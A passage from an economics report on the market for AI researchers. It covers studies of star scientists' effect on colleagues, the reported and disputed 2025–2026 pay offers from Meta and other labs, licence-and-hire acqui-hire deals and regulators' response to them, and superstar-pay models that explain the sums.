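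Output per scientist rose by 46% after the star arrived, excluding the star's own papers. But the output of people already in the department fell by about 6%, which is well within the margin of error. The gain came from later recruits, whose publication records on arrival were 64% stronger than those of earlier recruits. Few of them can have been the star's students, since the typical recruit had already been publishing elsewhere for almost ten years. Some stars may have brought friends or negotiated posts for them, but the departments hired only 2.8% more people in the three years after the star's arrival than in the three years before.

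Existing staff's output was flat on average, but scientists who had already cited the star's work nearly doubled theirs (a rise of 96%), while everyone else's may have fallen slightly. Those scientists had been producing only about 6% of the existing staff's output, so their gain added little to the total. Much of that gain seems to have come from writing papers with the star.

Agrawal and his co-authors give a simple model of why this might happen. A scientist's productivity is θ × A₁^a × A₂^b, where θ is personal ability, A₁ is the stock of knowledge among colleagues in the star's subject, and A₂ is the stock among everyone else. If the star adds a fraction s to A₁, the productivity of a scientist in the same subject rises by about s × a. Strong departments attract better applicants, so the star also improves future recruits in every subject, but most in the star's own. If the number of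 posts is fixed, more of them then go to people in the star's subject. Scientists in other subjects end up with fewer colleagues useful to them, and this can outweigh what they gain from having a star nearby.

The model also predicts that weaker departments gain more, because the same star adds a larger fraction to a small stock of knowledge. In this sample, the typical star's past work was equal to 29% of the whole department's. The data do show a large difference by rank:

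| Change after a star arrives | All departments | Top 25 | Outside the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per scientist, without the star's papers | +46% | −3% | +76% |
| Output per scientist who was there already | −6% | −46% | +9% |
| Past record of new recruits | +64% | +55% | +217% |

The 3% fall in the top 25 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 55% rise there is only weakly significant. The 46% fall among existing staff at top departments is statistically solid and rather surprising. One possible explanation is competition for money and posts, which the researchers suspect also held back scientists outside the star's subject.

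These moves were voluntary, but several checks count against the possibility that stars simply joined departments already on the rise. Output was flat in the years before the star came. When evolutionary biologists hired a star, developmental biology departments at the same universities did not improve, though they probably would have if the whole university had come into money. Controlling for National Science Foundation grants made little difference. But when Agrawal and his co-authors allowed each department its own long-term trend, the 46% gain shrank to about 22%. They call their results suggestive, and that seems right to me. I trust the recruiting effect more than the exact percentages, because Waldinger found the same effect in quite different circumstances.

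After a star left a biology department, the output of the remaining scientists fell by about 21% and the quality of later recruits by about 45%. A departure had a bigger effect than an arrival on existing staff, but not on recruiting. Departures may affect staff more because a departing star has had years to build working relationships, while a new one starts with few. Departments that stars chose to leave may also have already been in decline.

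The recruiting effect does little for a field as a whole, because most of the strong recruits who follow a star to one department would otherwise have worked at another. Agrawal and colleagues interpret their findings more as a redistribution of talent than as an increase in it.

### How much of a star's performance moves

A company that hires a star also needs the star to keep performing like one. In IESE Insight, the business school professor Boris Groysberg described a common belief that someone outstanding at Goldman Sachs could move to Morgan Stanley and do just as well. Groysberg tested this on security analysts, who study listed companies and advise investors on their shares. An analyst's main assets seem to be knowledge and judgement, which should be easy to take to a new employer.

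Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately, and that the decline lasted at least five years. The records, which Groysberg and Nanda described in an earlier draft, covered analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. How far an analyst fell depended on the kind of move:

- Analysts who joined a firm with weaker capabilities, or who moved alone, had the largest declines.
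- Analysts who moved between two equally capable firms did worse for two years and then recovered.
- Analysts who joined a more capable firm, or who brought teammates, had no significant decline.

So a good part of what had looked like personal talent depended on the firm and the team. Five years is also longer than the four years that stock in a typical AI pay package takes to vest. According to Agrawal and his co-authors, a later study by Groysberg and Lee found that stars who joined a firm to start a new activity had long-lasting declines, while those who reinforced an existing one had only short declines.

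Moving may not have caused all of the decline. Firms tend to hire people after unusually good years, and if some of that success was luck, the next few years will look worse wherever the person works. Analysts may also leave when they sense trouble ahead. But neither explanation easily accounts for the difference that teammates made, unless the analysts who could persuade colleagues to follow them were also the better ones.

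Patents give a very different impression. In *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, Cabral, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues (2020) used 37 years of American patent records to estimate how much of the difference in inventors' output comes from the inventors and how much from their employers. The records cover more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern, where two of them teach. The estimate relies on people who change employers, crediting a company if inventors generally patent more after joining it and crediting the inventor if he or she patents a great deal at every company. By this measure, inventors' human capital was 5 to 10 times as important as firms' capabilities.

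The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Groysberg and his co-authors measured how much performance falls after a move, while Cabral and his co-authors measured how much people differ from one another. If every inventor lost a fifth of his or her output after changing jobs, the best would still be far ahead of the rest, so nearly all the differences between inventors would still come from the person.

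Firms also have more influence than one might assume from a ratio of 5 or 10. If it is a ratio of variances, a typical difference between inventors is 2.2 to 3.2 times as large as a typical difference between firms on a logarithmic scale. For example, if an inventor one standard deviation above average produced twice as much as an average one, a firm one standard deviation above average would raise its inventors' output by 24% to 36%.

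Part of the contrast may still be real. An inventor can file patents at many kinds of company, but an analyst relies on the bank's sales staff and clients to spread and reward the work. The inventor's share may also include some of the team's contribution, if the same people keep inventing together after a move. Cabral and colleagues also found that highly talented inventors are drawn to firms that have weak inventing capabilities but employ other talented inventors. This fits the recruiting effect and suggests that a company without a strong research organisation can still attract good people once it has some.

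Analysts who moved with teammates kept up their performance, so buying a whole team looks like a sensible way to hire. However, some people who arrive through a takeover may soon leave, because they never chose their new employer.

A firm that buys an AI start-up can offer large retention awards to the people it most wants. In an acqui-hire, where the firm pays mainly to obtain staff, those people can often negotiate their own terms. Their teammates have less say in the deal, though they may be the people who kept the star productive.

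### What carries over to AI labs

None of these studies followed AI researchers. Most of the people they studied worked alone or in small groups, and a typical paper in evolutionary biology had about three authors. At a frontier lab, hundreds of people may work on the same model and share machines.

A star has more colleagues to help at an AI lab than in a university department. Only 9% of the existing staff in the biology departments Agrawal studied had ever cited the star who joined them, and those were the ones who gained. A much larger share of a lab's researchers work on problems that, say, a star in training methods knows well. Labs also keep a lot of their work secret, so the kind of help an academic star gives coauthors at other universities would mostly stay inside the company, at least until somebody leaves.

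A star would still have to influence hundreds of colleagues to justify a contract like Matt Deitke's through their output alone. His contract costs Meta as much each year as about fifty Anthropic employees. If a star raises colleagues' output by the 5.3% to 8.2% that coauthors lost in Azoulay's study of sudden deaths, it would take about 610 to 940 colleagues to add the output of fifty people. Someone who sets a whole lab's direction might influence that many, but an adviser to a team of thirty would not. The calculation leaves out the star's own work and any better use of the chips that the colleagues share, which could be worth more than their time.

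When a lab promises a new star a large share of its chips, other researchers can also lose out, because their experiments have to wait. Agrawal's team suspected the same problem in biology, where money and posts may have shifted towards the star's subject. It could well be worse in an AI lab, because computing power takes up so much of the budget.

The recruiting effect should carry over better, since it depends only on good researchers wanting to work with other good researchers. It should be strongest at a lab that is behind and has many places to fill, since one more star adds little at a leading lab that already has plenty of talent. The effect is hard to observe in a bidding war, though, because every recruit gets a fortune and may have come for the money rather than the star.

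The portability results would worry a lagging lab more. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab gives up its code, its internal records of which experiments failed, and the engineers who kept the training runs going. Someone who goes alone to a weaker lab to start a new project meets every condition under which analysts did worst. But Groysberg's team measured the analysts' performance, and a hiring company cares about its own results. A researcher who becomes less productive after moving may still bring know-how that the new employer lacked, and explaining one mistake to avoid could save months of work.

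A resignation from a frontier lab could do more damage than the deaths in Azoulay's studies, because a researcher who leaves can join a rival, recruit former colleagues and reveal what the lab was planning. But the researcher can still talk to former colleagues, so some of the spillover may survive the move.

The biggest difference between academic science and AI may be timing. After a star died, coauthors' losses took three or four years to show clearly, and biology departments' output began to rise two years after a star arrived. AI labs hire in weeks and finish many experiments in days, so the effects should appear sooner there than among scientists who wait years for their next grant. These studies give no way to estimate how much sooner, which matters a great deal to a company that may have only a few months' lead from any new idea.

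## What firms paid for researchers and teams

Employers rarely publish what they pay individual researchers. Most of the best-known pay figures from 2025 come from anonymous sources, a rival's chief executive, or a company with reasons to play the number down, and some are for offers that nobody accepted. The prices paid for whole teams are somewhat more reliable, but it is hard to tell how much of the money was for the people.

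### The offers of 2025

The best-known figure is still the $100 million signing bonus that Sam Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI staff. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him as saying on his brother's podcast that Meta was making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with yearly pay even higher than the bonus.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that the sum was total compensation and disputed how common it was. According to *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025), he implied that only a few candidates for very senior posts might have had offers of that size, and told staff that "the market's hot. It's not that hot." Lucas Beyer, who was leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, wrote that none of the three had received $100 million for signing.

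Bosworth's version is plausible for the leaders of a new lab. Most of Meta's named top officers earn between $20 million and $24 million a year, so $100 million over four years would pay a recruit about as much. But *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, like Altman a rival of Meta, confirmed that the offers were real. And if the New York Times was right about Matt Deitke's $250 million, either pay rose that summer or Bosworth had understated it.

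Wired reported that Meta's largest pay packages came to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called this false. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview that many of the published numbers were inaccurate but that there was "an absolute premium" for the best people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*.

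Bloomberg put the pay package for Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team, at $200 million over several years. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* adds that this was more than Apple paid any of its top leaders except the chief executive, and that Apple declined to make a counter-offer. If paid over four years, the package would average $50 million a year. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, received $63 million in 2024.

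The largest figure comes from an offer that failed. *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. When Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. His main target was Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder who had spent years at Facebook. People familiar with the offer told the Wall Street Journal that it could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance.

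Stone called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the stock rising. He gave no lower number. The Journal's sources had also described the $1.5 billion as conditional, a maximum that Tulloch would reach only if nearly everything went well.

Tulloch joined Meta after all in October 2025, on terms that neither side made public, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*. Eleven months later he was leaving. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had waited to leave until Meta launched its new models and its assistant, Muse. Accounts of a researcher who joined Meta for more than $1 billion and left within a year seem to confuse the offer Tulloch refused with the one he accepted, which may have been larger or much smaller.

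British companies have to file accounts, so the pay figures for OpenAI's London company don't rely on anonymous sources. The company had 110 employees in 2025, who shared £87 million in pay and £168 million in stock, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. That averages £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million the year before. The average includes sales and policy staff, but researchers were paid the most.

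| Payment | Amount | Origin of the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | $100 million each | Altman, in public | Meta and one recruit dispute it |
| Meta's largest packages | Up to $300 million over four years | Wired | Meta disputes it |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years | New York Times | Reported, not confirmed |
| Ruoming Pang | $200 million over several years | Bloomberg | Reported, not confirmed |
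| Andrew Tulloch, offer he refused | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Wall Street Journal | Meta disputes it |
| Andrew Tulloch, offer he accepted | Unknown | None | Not public |
| Average employee, OpenAI London, 2025 | £2.3 million | Company accounts | Confirmed |

These cases are unusual even among star researchers. In June 2025 Meta signed four well-known OpenAI researchers in a single day, and Fortune named all four but did not report their pay. According to Axios, The New York Times put Meta's usual offer to an elite researcher in the tens of millions of dollars. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) gives median pay of about $400,000 a year for Meta's research scientists, so a researcher on $20 million over four years would earn about twelve times the median.

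Tulloch's career shows how much pay had risen. When OpenAI tried to hire him in 2016, it was offering recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Tulloch was making $800,000 a year at Facebook, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was worried about taking such a large pay cut. The disputed 2025 offer, spread evenly over six years, would have come to as much as $250 million a year, about 300 times his 2016 pay.

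### Why the headline figure is rarely what anyone receives

A large package has up to five parts: a salary, a signing bonus, compensation for stock the recruit gives up by leaving their old job, new stock that vests over several years, and payments that depend on performance. Reporters add these together at their highest plausible value.

Accounts differ on the form of Meta's stock awards. Axios described options, while Bort and Temkin expected restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive once they have stayed long enough or met a target. Lutz wrote that the stock often vested immediately. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reported that some recruits got far more in cash and other liquid pay than rivals offered in slow-vesting options. These accounts could all be true of different people.

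The choice between stock units and options matters most when the share price falls. After a 20% drop, $10 million of stock units are still worth $8 million, but recruits can't profitably exercise options granted at the earlier price until the shares recover. Options are therefore best for recruits who receive them when a company's shares are cheap. Axios pointed out that Meta's shares had just reached a record high.

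Suppose a researcher accepts an invented but realistic package with a headline value of $100 million over four years:

- $8 million in salary
- $12 million on signing, to replace stock lost at the old employer
- $60 million in stock units, a quarter of which vest each year
- $20 million if the lab meets certain goals by the end of the fourth year

If the researcher leaves after exactly one year and the share price has not changed, the package pays $29 million, $12 million of which only replaces what the researcher already had. Leaving a month earlier would also forfeit the first $15 million of stock. If the researcher stays all four years, the lab meets its goals, and the shares double before any of them vest, the package pays $160 million.

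Many people do leave early. According to People in AI, a firm that tracks the industry's workforce, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Some of those who left will have been there long enough to collect everything they were offered. But with that much turnover, Meta must end up paying much less than the total of its headline offers.

A Meta employee can sell vested shares on the stock market, but an OpenAI or Anthropic employee has had to wait for a flotation or a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff. Until then, as 宁明亮Seerning explains, the stock's value is whatever investors agreed on in the latest funding round. About two-thirds of what OpenAI's London staff received in 2025 was stock, so even the best-documented figure in the table depends partly on a valuation.

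### Who said no

Meta contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and had hired at least ten by August 2025, according to Jin and Hagey. It is unclear how many of the others received a firm offer. Those who turned Meta down said they thought OpenAI was closest to building artificial general intelligence, preferred a smaller company, or did not want their work to serve a business that depends on advertising. Axios reports that Meta's weak record in generative AI also made some candidates hesitate. A company that is behind has to pay extra to hire researchers who care about working at the front of the field.

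Meta had less success recruiting from Anthropic. It had hired at least two people from there, both of whom had worked at Meta before. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still at the company, and many had known each other for over a decade through effective altruism, a movement whose members worried early about AI going out of control.

Nobody left Thinking Machines that summer. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer*, drawing on Wired, reports that Meta's offers ranged from $200 million to more than $1 billion, and that there were doubts among the staff about the leadership and direction of Meta's new lab. The lab's head, Alexandr Wang, had built a training-data company and had little experience of AI research. TechSpot also relayed an unconfirmed story that someone had rejected $1.25 billion over four years.

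Altman told his researchers that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but the refusals don't clearly show that money doesn't matter. Investors had valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion, so a co-founder with a 5% stake would have had $600 million on paper, with the prospect of much more, and would have given up some or all of that by leaving. Tulloch also changed his mind within months. The second offer may have been better, he may have come to think less of the start-up's chances, or he may have had the "personal" reasons that Thinking Machines gave.

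A founder who refuses to sell a company can still lose its staff to the bidder. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, refused to sell his start-up, Safe Superintelligence, to Meta. Meta then hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

### How employers tried to keep their people

OpenAI had the most to lose and responded mainly with stock. It gave employees more stock than its competitors did, let new employees' options vest sooner, and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

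Extra unvested stock makes an employee more expensive to poach. If a researcher would lose $20 million by resigning, a rival's $60 million offer would leave them only $40 million better off. Faster vesting makes a job more attractive to someone choosing between offers, because less of the pay depends on staying, but it gives that person less reason to stay afterwards. OpenAI seems to have judged that it needed to attract recruits as well as keep existing staff.

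A $1.5 million bonus would not keep someone with a nine-figure offer, but it could well keep a good engineer who was thinking of leaving with them. For a lab trying to keep teams together, that may be the better use of the money, since several hundred such bonuses cost about as much as one offer like Tulloch's, even at a third of its reported maximum.

Other employers competed on different terms. Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and told staff at his company, xAI, that it was "hyper merit-based" and that its stock had more room to grow. He also hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta. Sutskever recruited little-known people he could train and discouraged them from naming their employer on LinkedIn. Google lost more than 20 researchers and engineers to Microsoft. It has not published retention terms to compare with OpenAI's, and its largest known payments for talent went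 to people outside the company.

### Pay in 2026

No individual offer reported in 2026 seems to have exceeded the one Tulloch refused, but high pay did spread to more junior hires. In November, the investor Jason Calacanis said on the podcast *All-In* that Anthropic had offered a new computer science graduate $40 million in stock over four years, according to 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed the offer, and a podcast host's story about an unnamed graduate is weak evidence.

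In China, a recruiter put pay for the most sought-after new PhDs at 8 to 9 million yuan a year, or about $1.2 to $1.3 million. 宁明亮Seerning, who repeats the figure, warns that no company has confirmed it. Anthropic's average pay per employee is nearly $1.3 million a year, based on its own filings. That is much better evidence that large sums no longer go only to a few famous researchers.

### Buying a team without buying the company

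Hiring people one at a time breaks up the teams that made them productive. An acqui-hire keeps a team together. Silicon Valley companies have done such deals since the 2000s, usually to rescue a few engineers from a failing start-up, and in the older version they bought the start-up or its assets. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) describes how the newer version, often called a reverse acqui-hire, involves no purchase of the company at all. Google's deal with Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding assistant, went through four steps in July 2025:

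1. Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion, and received a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Windsurf still owned the technology and could license it to others.
2. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen, and members of the research and development team went to work at Google.
3. Windsurf's investors kept their shares and got cash out of the licence fee, according to StartupTalky's *Google Taps Windsurf Talent to Supercharge AI Push*.
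4. The rest of Windsurf carried on as a company without its leaders. Another start-up, Cognition AI, bought it the same month.

Google could have offered jobs to Mohan and Chen without paying Windsurf, but hiring people to build a product that competes with their old employer's invites a lawsuit over trade secrets. A licence removes most of that risk. The fee also gives investors a reason to cooperate, and it helps the founders, who would find it hard to raise money again if they left their backers with nothing.

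Speed is another attraction of licence-and-hire deals. Hutchinson (2026) notes that large acquisitions are taking longer to complete after signing, partly because of regulators. A licence and a set of job offers can take effect within days, which helps in a field where a lead lasts months.

Meta bought a minority stake instead of a licence. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the data company that Wang ran, and hired Wang and several colleagues. Scale paid the money out to its shareholders as a cash dividend. Bort and Temkin estimated that Wang's share was probably more than $100 million. Founders can therefore be paid both as owners and as employees, and only their pay as employees depends on their staying.

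Six deals account for most of the money. The dates and most of the names of the people who moved come from a letter that US Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the competition authorities. The price for Character.AI, a chatbot company, comes from *Geniul în AI pentru care Google a plătit 2,7 miliarde de dolari* (Jucan, 2026).

| Buyer and start-up | Date | Price | What the buyer got on paper | Who moved |
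|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | March 2024 | About $650 million | Access to its models | Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | No confirmed figure | Licence | The co-founders and some of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive licence | The co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49% of the company | Alexandr Wang and other senior staff |
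| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and research staff |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | About $20 billion | Non-exclusive licence | Jonathan Ross, Sunny Madra and other staff |

The known prices add up to about $40 billion, but 86% of that is from the Scale and Groq deals, in which the buyers got substantial assets as well as people. Meta got a 49% stake in Scale, which the deal valued at $29 billion. Nvidia got the right to use Groq's designs for chips that run finished AI models, a market where Groq had been a competitor. The Character.AI deal is a better guide to what a company would pay for star researchers, because Google already had the technology to build chatbots. Shazeer, the person Google most wanted, left for its biggest rival in June 2026, less than two years after the deal.

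No later acqui-hire seems to have matched Groq's price. In May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to pay Contextual AI roughly $100 million for a licence and more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). That is less than $5 million per researcher, excluding their Google salary and stock, which suggests that a capable team without a world-famous researcher costs far less per head than a star.

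### The people who stay behind

When one company buys another outright, it has to pay for every share, and employees normally get money for their vested options. If a buyer paid $2.4 billion for a start-up, an employee with options on 0.1% of it could expect up to $2.4 million, less the cost of exercising them and whatever investors were entitled to take first. After an acqui-hire, the same employee has options on a company that has lost its founders. The licence fee goes to the company, and its directors decide how much to pay out. Any dividend goes to shareholders, so employees who haven't exercised their options don't receive it.

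How badly employees and investors fare depends on the deal. *The Acqui-Hire Map*, from the careers site Fast AI Startup Jobs, describes employees left with worthless options, but it gives a general picture, not an audited count. Investors do not always do well either. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, so Microsoft's $650 million fee could not have repaid all of it. Heavybit reports that some investors still got back 1 to 1.5 times what they had put in. That is possible if others took less, and Microsoft was itself the largest investor.

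Scale's shareholders received a dividend, but within weeks of the deal the company cut 200 full-time employees, or 14% of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Scale had depended on selling data to several competing labs, which did not want Meta to learn what they were working on. Google, its largest customer, cut ties, and so did OpenAI, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By December 2025 Scale was also cutting pay, and one investor compared it to a "gutted fish".

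So the purchase reduced the value of what Meta had bought, and 700 employees and contractors who had no part in the decision lost their work. Meta may have considered the loss in value acceptable if it mainly wanted Wang and his colleagues.

### What competition authorities have done

American law has two main controls on mergers. The Clayton Act bans acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large acquisitions in advance so that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice can examine them. In 2026 the reporting threshold was $133.9 million.

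The second law applies only to a firm that buys voting shares or assets, as American Action Forum's *FTC eyes reverse acquihires in AI sector* explains. A job offer is not such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence leaves the asset with its owner, so the buyer can argue that it has acquired nothing it must report. However, if companies structure a deal to avoid reporting it, federal rules let the authorities ignore the structure and judge the deal by its substance. The authorities have to show that avoidance was the purpose, and a company can answer that it only wanted to move quickly.

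The authorities began looking into individual deals in 2024. The FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft's deal with Inflection and an informal inquiry into Amazon's with Adept, and the Department of Justice later began examining Google's with Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced a broader look at talent acquisition deals. None of the deals had been reversed by then, according to The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That week another commissioner, Mark Meador, said that the FTC could examine such a deal even if nobody had reported it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026).

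Warren and her fellow senators called the Scale, Windsurf and Groq deals "de facto mergers" and urged the authorities to block or reverse any that broke the law. Ferguson has preferred to go case by case, and said on a podcast that the FTC would not set general rules for acqui-hires, according to Proskauer. But in March 2026 the FTC asked the public whether its reporting requirements should cover acqui-hires. It did so as part of a wider consultation, described in A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster*, after a federal court struck down the agency's expanded reporting form.

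Ferguson told MLex (2026) that by June the FTC had got better at finding out about these deals before they closed, but was still studying whether its legal powers were sufficient. Early notice matters because a completed acqui-hire is very hard to undo. A court cannot order researchers to return to a start-up they have left, and little of the start-up may remain by then. Ferguson also told companies that they no longer needed to structure deals this way, because his agency would not hold up a lawful merger.

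Regulators disagree about what the harm would be. Meador worries that a rich company might hire researchers to keep them away from rivals, without giving them anything useful to do. Ferguson thinks that AI companies are more likely to buy technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a competitor, because the market for language models is so competitive. He said he would still act on documents that showed otherwise. But a rule that made it harder to hire a whole team would limit where its members could work, and would probably lower their pay.

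Avoiding review cannot be the whole explanation for these deals. Google paid roughly $100 million in its deal with Contextual AI, which was below the reporting threshold, so an ordinary purchase at that price would not normally have needed a filing. Google still chose a licence and job offers, perhaps because it wanted about twenty researchers and had no use for the rest of the company.

The European Commission's merger rules are based on turnover, and a young AI company may have very little. The Commission used to accept cases from member states that had no power to review the deals themselves, until the European Court of Justice ruled this illegal in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing firm. According to *A new approach to competition policy*, the Commission now relies on countries whose own laws let them call in smaller deals. Torys reports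 that the Commission is encouraging those countries to refer acqui-hires. PYMNTS reported that Olivier Guersent, who was the Commission's top competition official, argued that a company's workforce should count as an asset in merger reviews. If American authorities took the same view, hiring most of a start-up's staff could require a filing even if the buyer acquired none of its shares or code.

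## Why firms offered so much

A researcher can earn a hundred times as much as a colleague without being a hundred times better. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained how in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Small differences in ability produce enormous differences in pay when several mediocre performers are a poor substitute for one good one, and when one performer can serve a huge market at little extra cost. A singer does the same work to record an album whether a thousand people buy it or ten million, so if most listeners slightly prefer one singer, that singer gets most of the money.

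AI research fits this description fairly well. Finding a better training method takes the same effort whether the lab then uses it on 1,000 chips or 100,000. And five researchers who miss the method can't replace one who finds it.

### Small differences in talent at large firms

Gabaix and Landier modeled this for chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model, a firm of value S gains S × C × T from hiring a manager of talent T, where C is a constant for how much talent matters, and pays a wage that depends on T. Each firm considers better managers until the next one would add more to the wage than to the gain. Because the same increase in talent is worth more to a larger firm, the largest firm hires the best manager, the second largest hires the second best, and so on.

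In a simple example, one AI lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute and another spends $4 billion. One available researcher would make either lab's budget 2% more useful, and a second would make it 1% more useful. The better researcher is therefore worth $100 million a year more than the other to the big lab, and $40 million more to the small one. The big lab hires the better researcher, but it has to pay at least $40 million more than the other researcher earns, because the small lab would offer up to that much more. If the small lab's budget grows to $9 billion, the gap in pay rises to at least $90 million, even though neither researcher has improved. A star's pay therefore depends heavily on the budget of the second-richest bidder. By 2025 several companies were spending billions on AI research, and that alone could have raised pay a great deal.

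Gabaix and Landier fitted their model to large American companies and found tiny differences in talent. Replacing the 250th best chief executive with the best one would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%, but for a company worth $1 trillion, that is $160 million. In their calibration, pay falls roughly with the cube root of rank, so the top executive earns about 6.3 times as much as number 250. If every firm becomes six times as large, every gap in pay also grows sixfold, which matches what happened to American executives between 1980 and 2003.

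Other economists attribute much of that rise to weak boards that let executives overpay themselves. Gabaix, Landier and a co-author later found some support for the firm-size explanation. From 2007 to 2009, average firm value fell by 17% and executive pay by 28%. Over the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. A $250 million contract is therefore no evidence of a gigantic difference in ability, though AI researchers may differ more than chief executives seem to.

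### What one per cent is worth

Suppose a lab spends K dollars a year on research compute, and a new researcher makes that spending more useful by a fraction e. The researcher might choose better experiments, or find a method that gets the same result from fewer chips. The lab then gets as much out of its budget as if it had spent eK more. If K is $10 billion and e is 1%, the gain is equivalent to an extra $100 million of compute spending a year.

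The formula assumes that the last dollar the lab spends on chips is worth about a dollar to it. If the lab cannot get more chips at any price, eK understates the gain. Also, e should measure the researcher's advantage over whoever would otherwise fill the job, who might well manage 0.7% instead of 1%.

Changing the assumptions changes the answer a lot:

| Assumption, with K at $10 billion | What the researcher is worth |
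|---|---|
| A certain gain of 1% | $100 million a year |
| One chance in ten of a 5% gain, otherwise nothing | $50 million a year on average |
| The same, with one chance in ten of a 3% loss | $20 million a year on average |
| A 1% gain that ten people produce together | $10 million a year each, if they share it equally |
| A 1% gain that ends when the person leaves after a year | $100 million in total |
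| A 1% gain that outlasts the person but halves each year as rivals catch up | $200 million in total |

An uncertain hire can still be a sensible one. The long shot in the second row would be worth $50 million a year even though nine out of ten such hires achieve nothing. A lab does better if it can dismiss the failures. Suppose the long shot costs $60 million a year. Keeping the person for four years regardless loses $40 million on average. If the lab instead finds out after one year whether the hire has succeeded, and keeps only the successes, it makes about $120 million on average. But rivals may find out too, and someone who has visibly produced a gain of $500 million a year will not stay for $60 million.

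A star researcher can lose a firm money by taking chips away from better projects. A famous researcher with a wrong idea and a tenth of the cluster can waste $1 billion a year, far more than a mediocre one with a small allocation could.

A researcher's value is harder to calculate when the work is done by a team. If ten people together produce a 5% gain, worth $500 million a year, and the work would collapse if any one of them left, then each departure would cost the lab the full $500 million. The lab cannot pay every member that much, because the total would be $5 billion a year, ten times what the team is worth. A rival can therefore offer one member far more than a tenth of the gain, provided that person can rebuild the work elsewhere. Evidence on stock analysts who moved alone suggests that many researchers could not.

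The last rows of the table depend on what the researcher contributes. A method stays in the lab's code after its inventor leaves, but good judgement about next year's experiments goes with the person. Budgets also matter. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute spending three- or fourfold a year, and the same 1% is worth three or four times as much after a year of such growth. A firm that expects this growth has a reason to sign people early and on long contracts.

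### Zuckerberg's and Ng's arguments

Mark Zuckerberg made a version of this argument in a July 2025 interview, which Siegler quotes at length in *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*. Because Meta planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, Zuckerberg thought it made sense to do whatever it took to get "50 or 70" top researchers. He said Meta's spending on recruiting was "actually still quite small compared to the overall investment". He also wanted a team small enough for its members to hold the whole project in their heads, which made it more important to hire the very best. And he thought Meta should act as if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within two or three years, which would leave little time to train anyone.

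Andrew Ng, who led an early effort to scale up AI about a decade before, compared pay with hardware spending in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* (2025). A typical software start-up might spend 70% to 80% of its money on salaries, so doubling everybody's pay would ruin it. Meta expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion that year, a good part of it for AI, so a few billion more on salaries was a modest addition if it meant that people used the hardware well. Ng had once built spreadsheets to divide a budget between staff and chips, using a formula for how much each combination would produce. The best split has since moved heavily towards chips.

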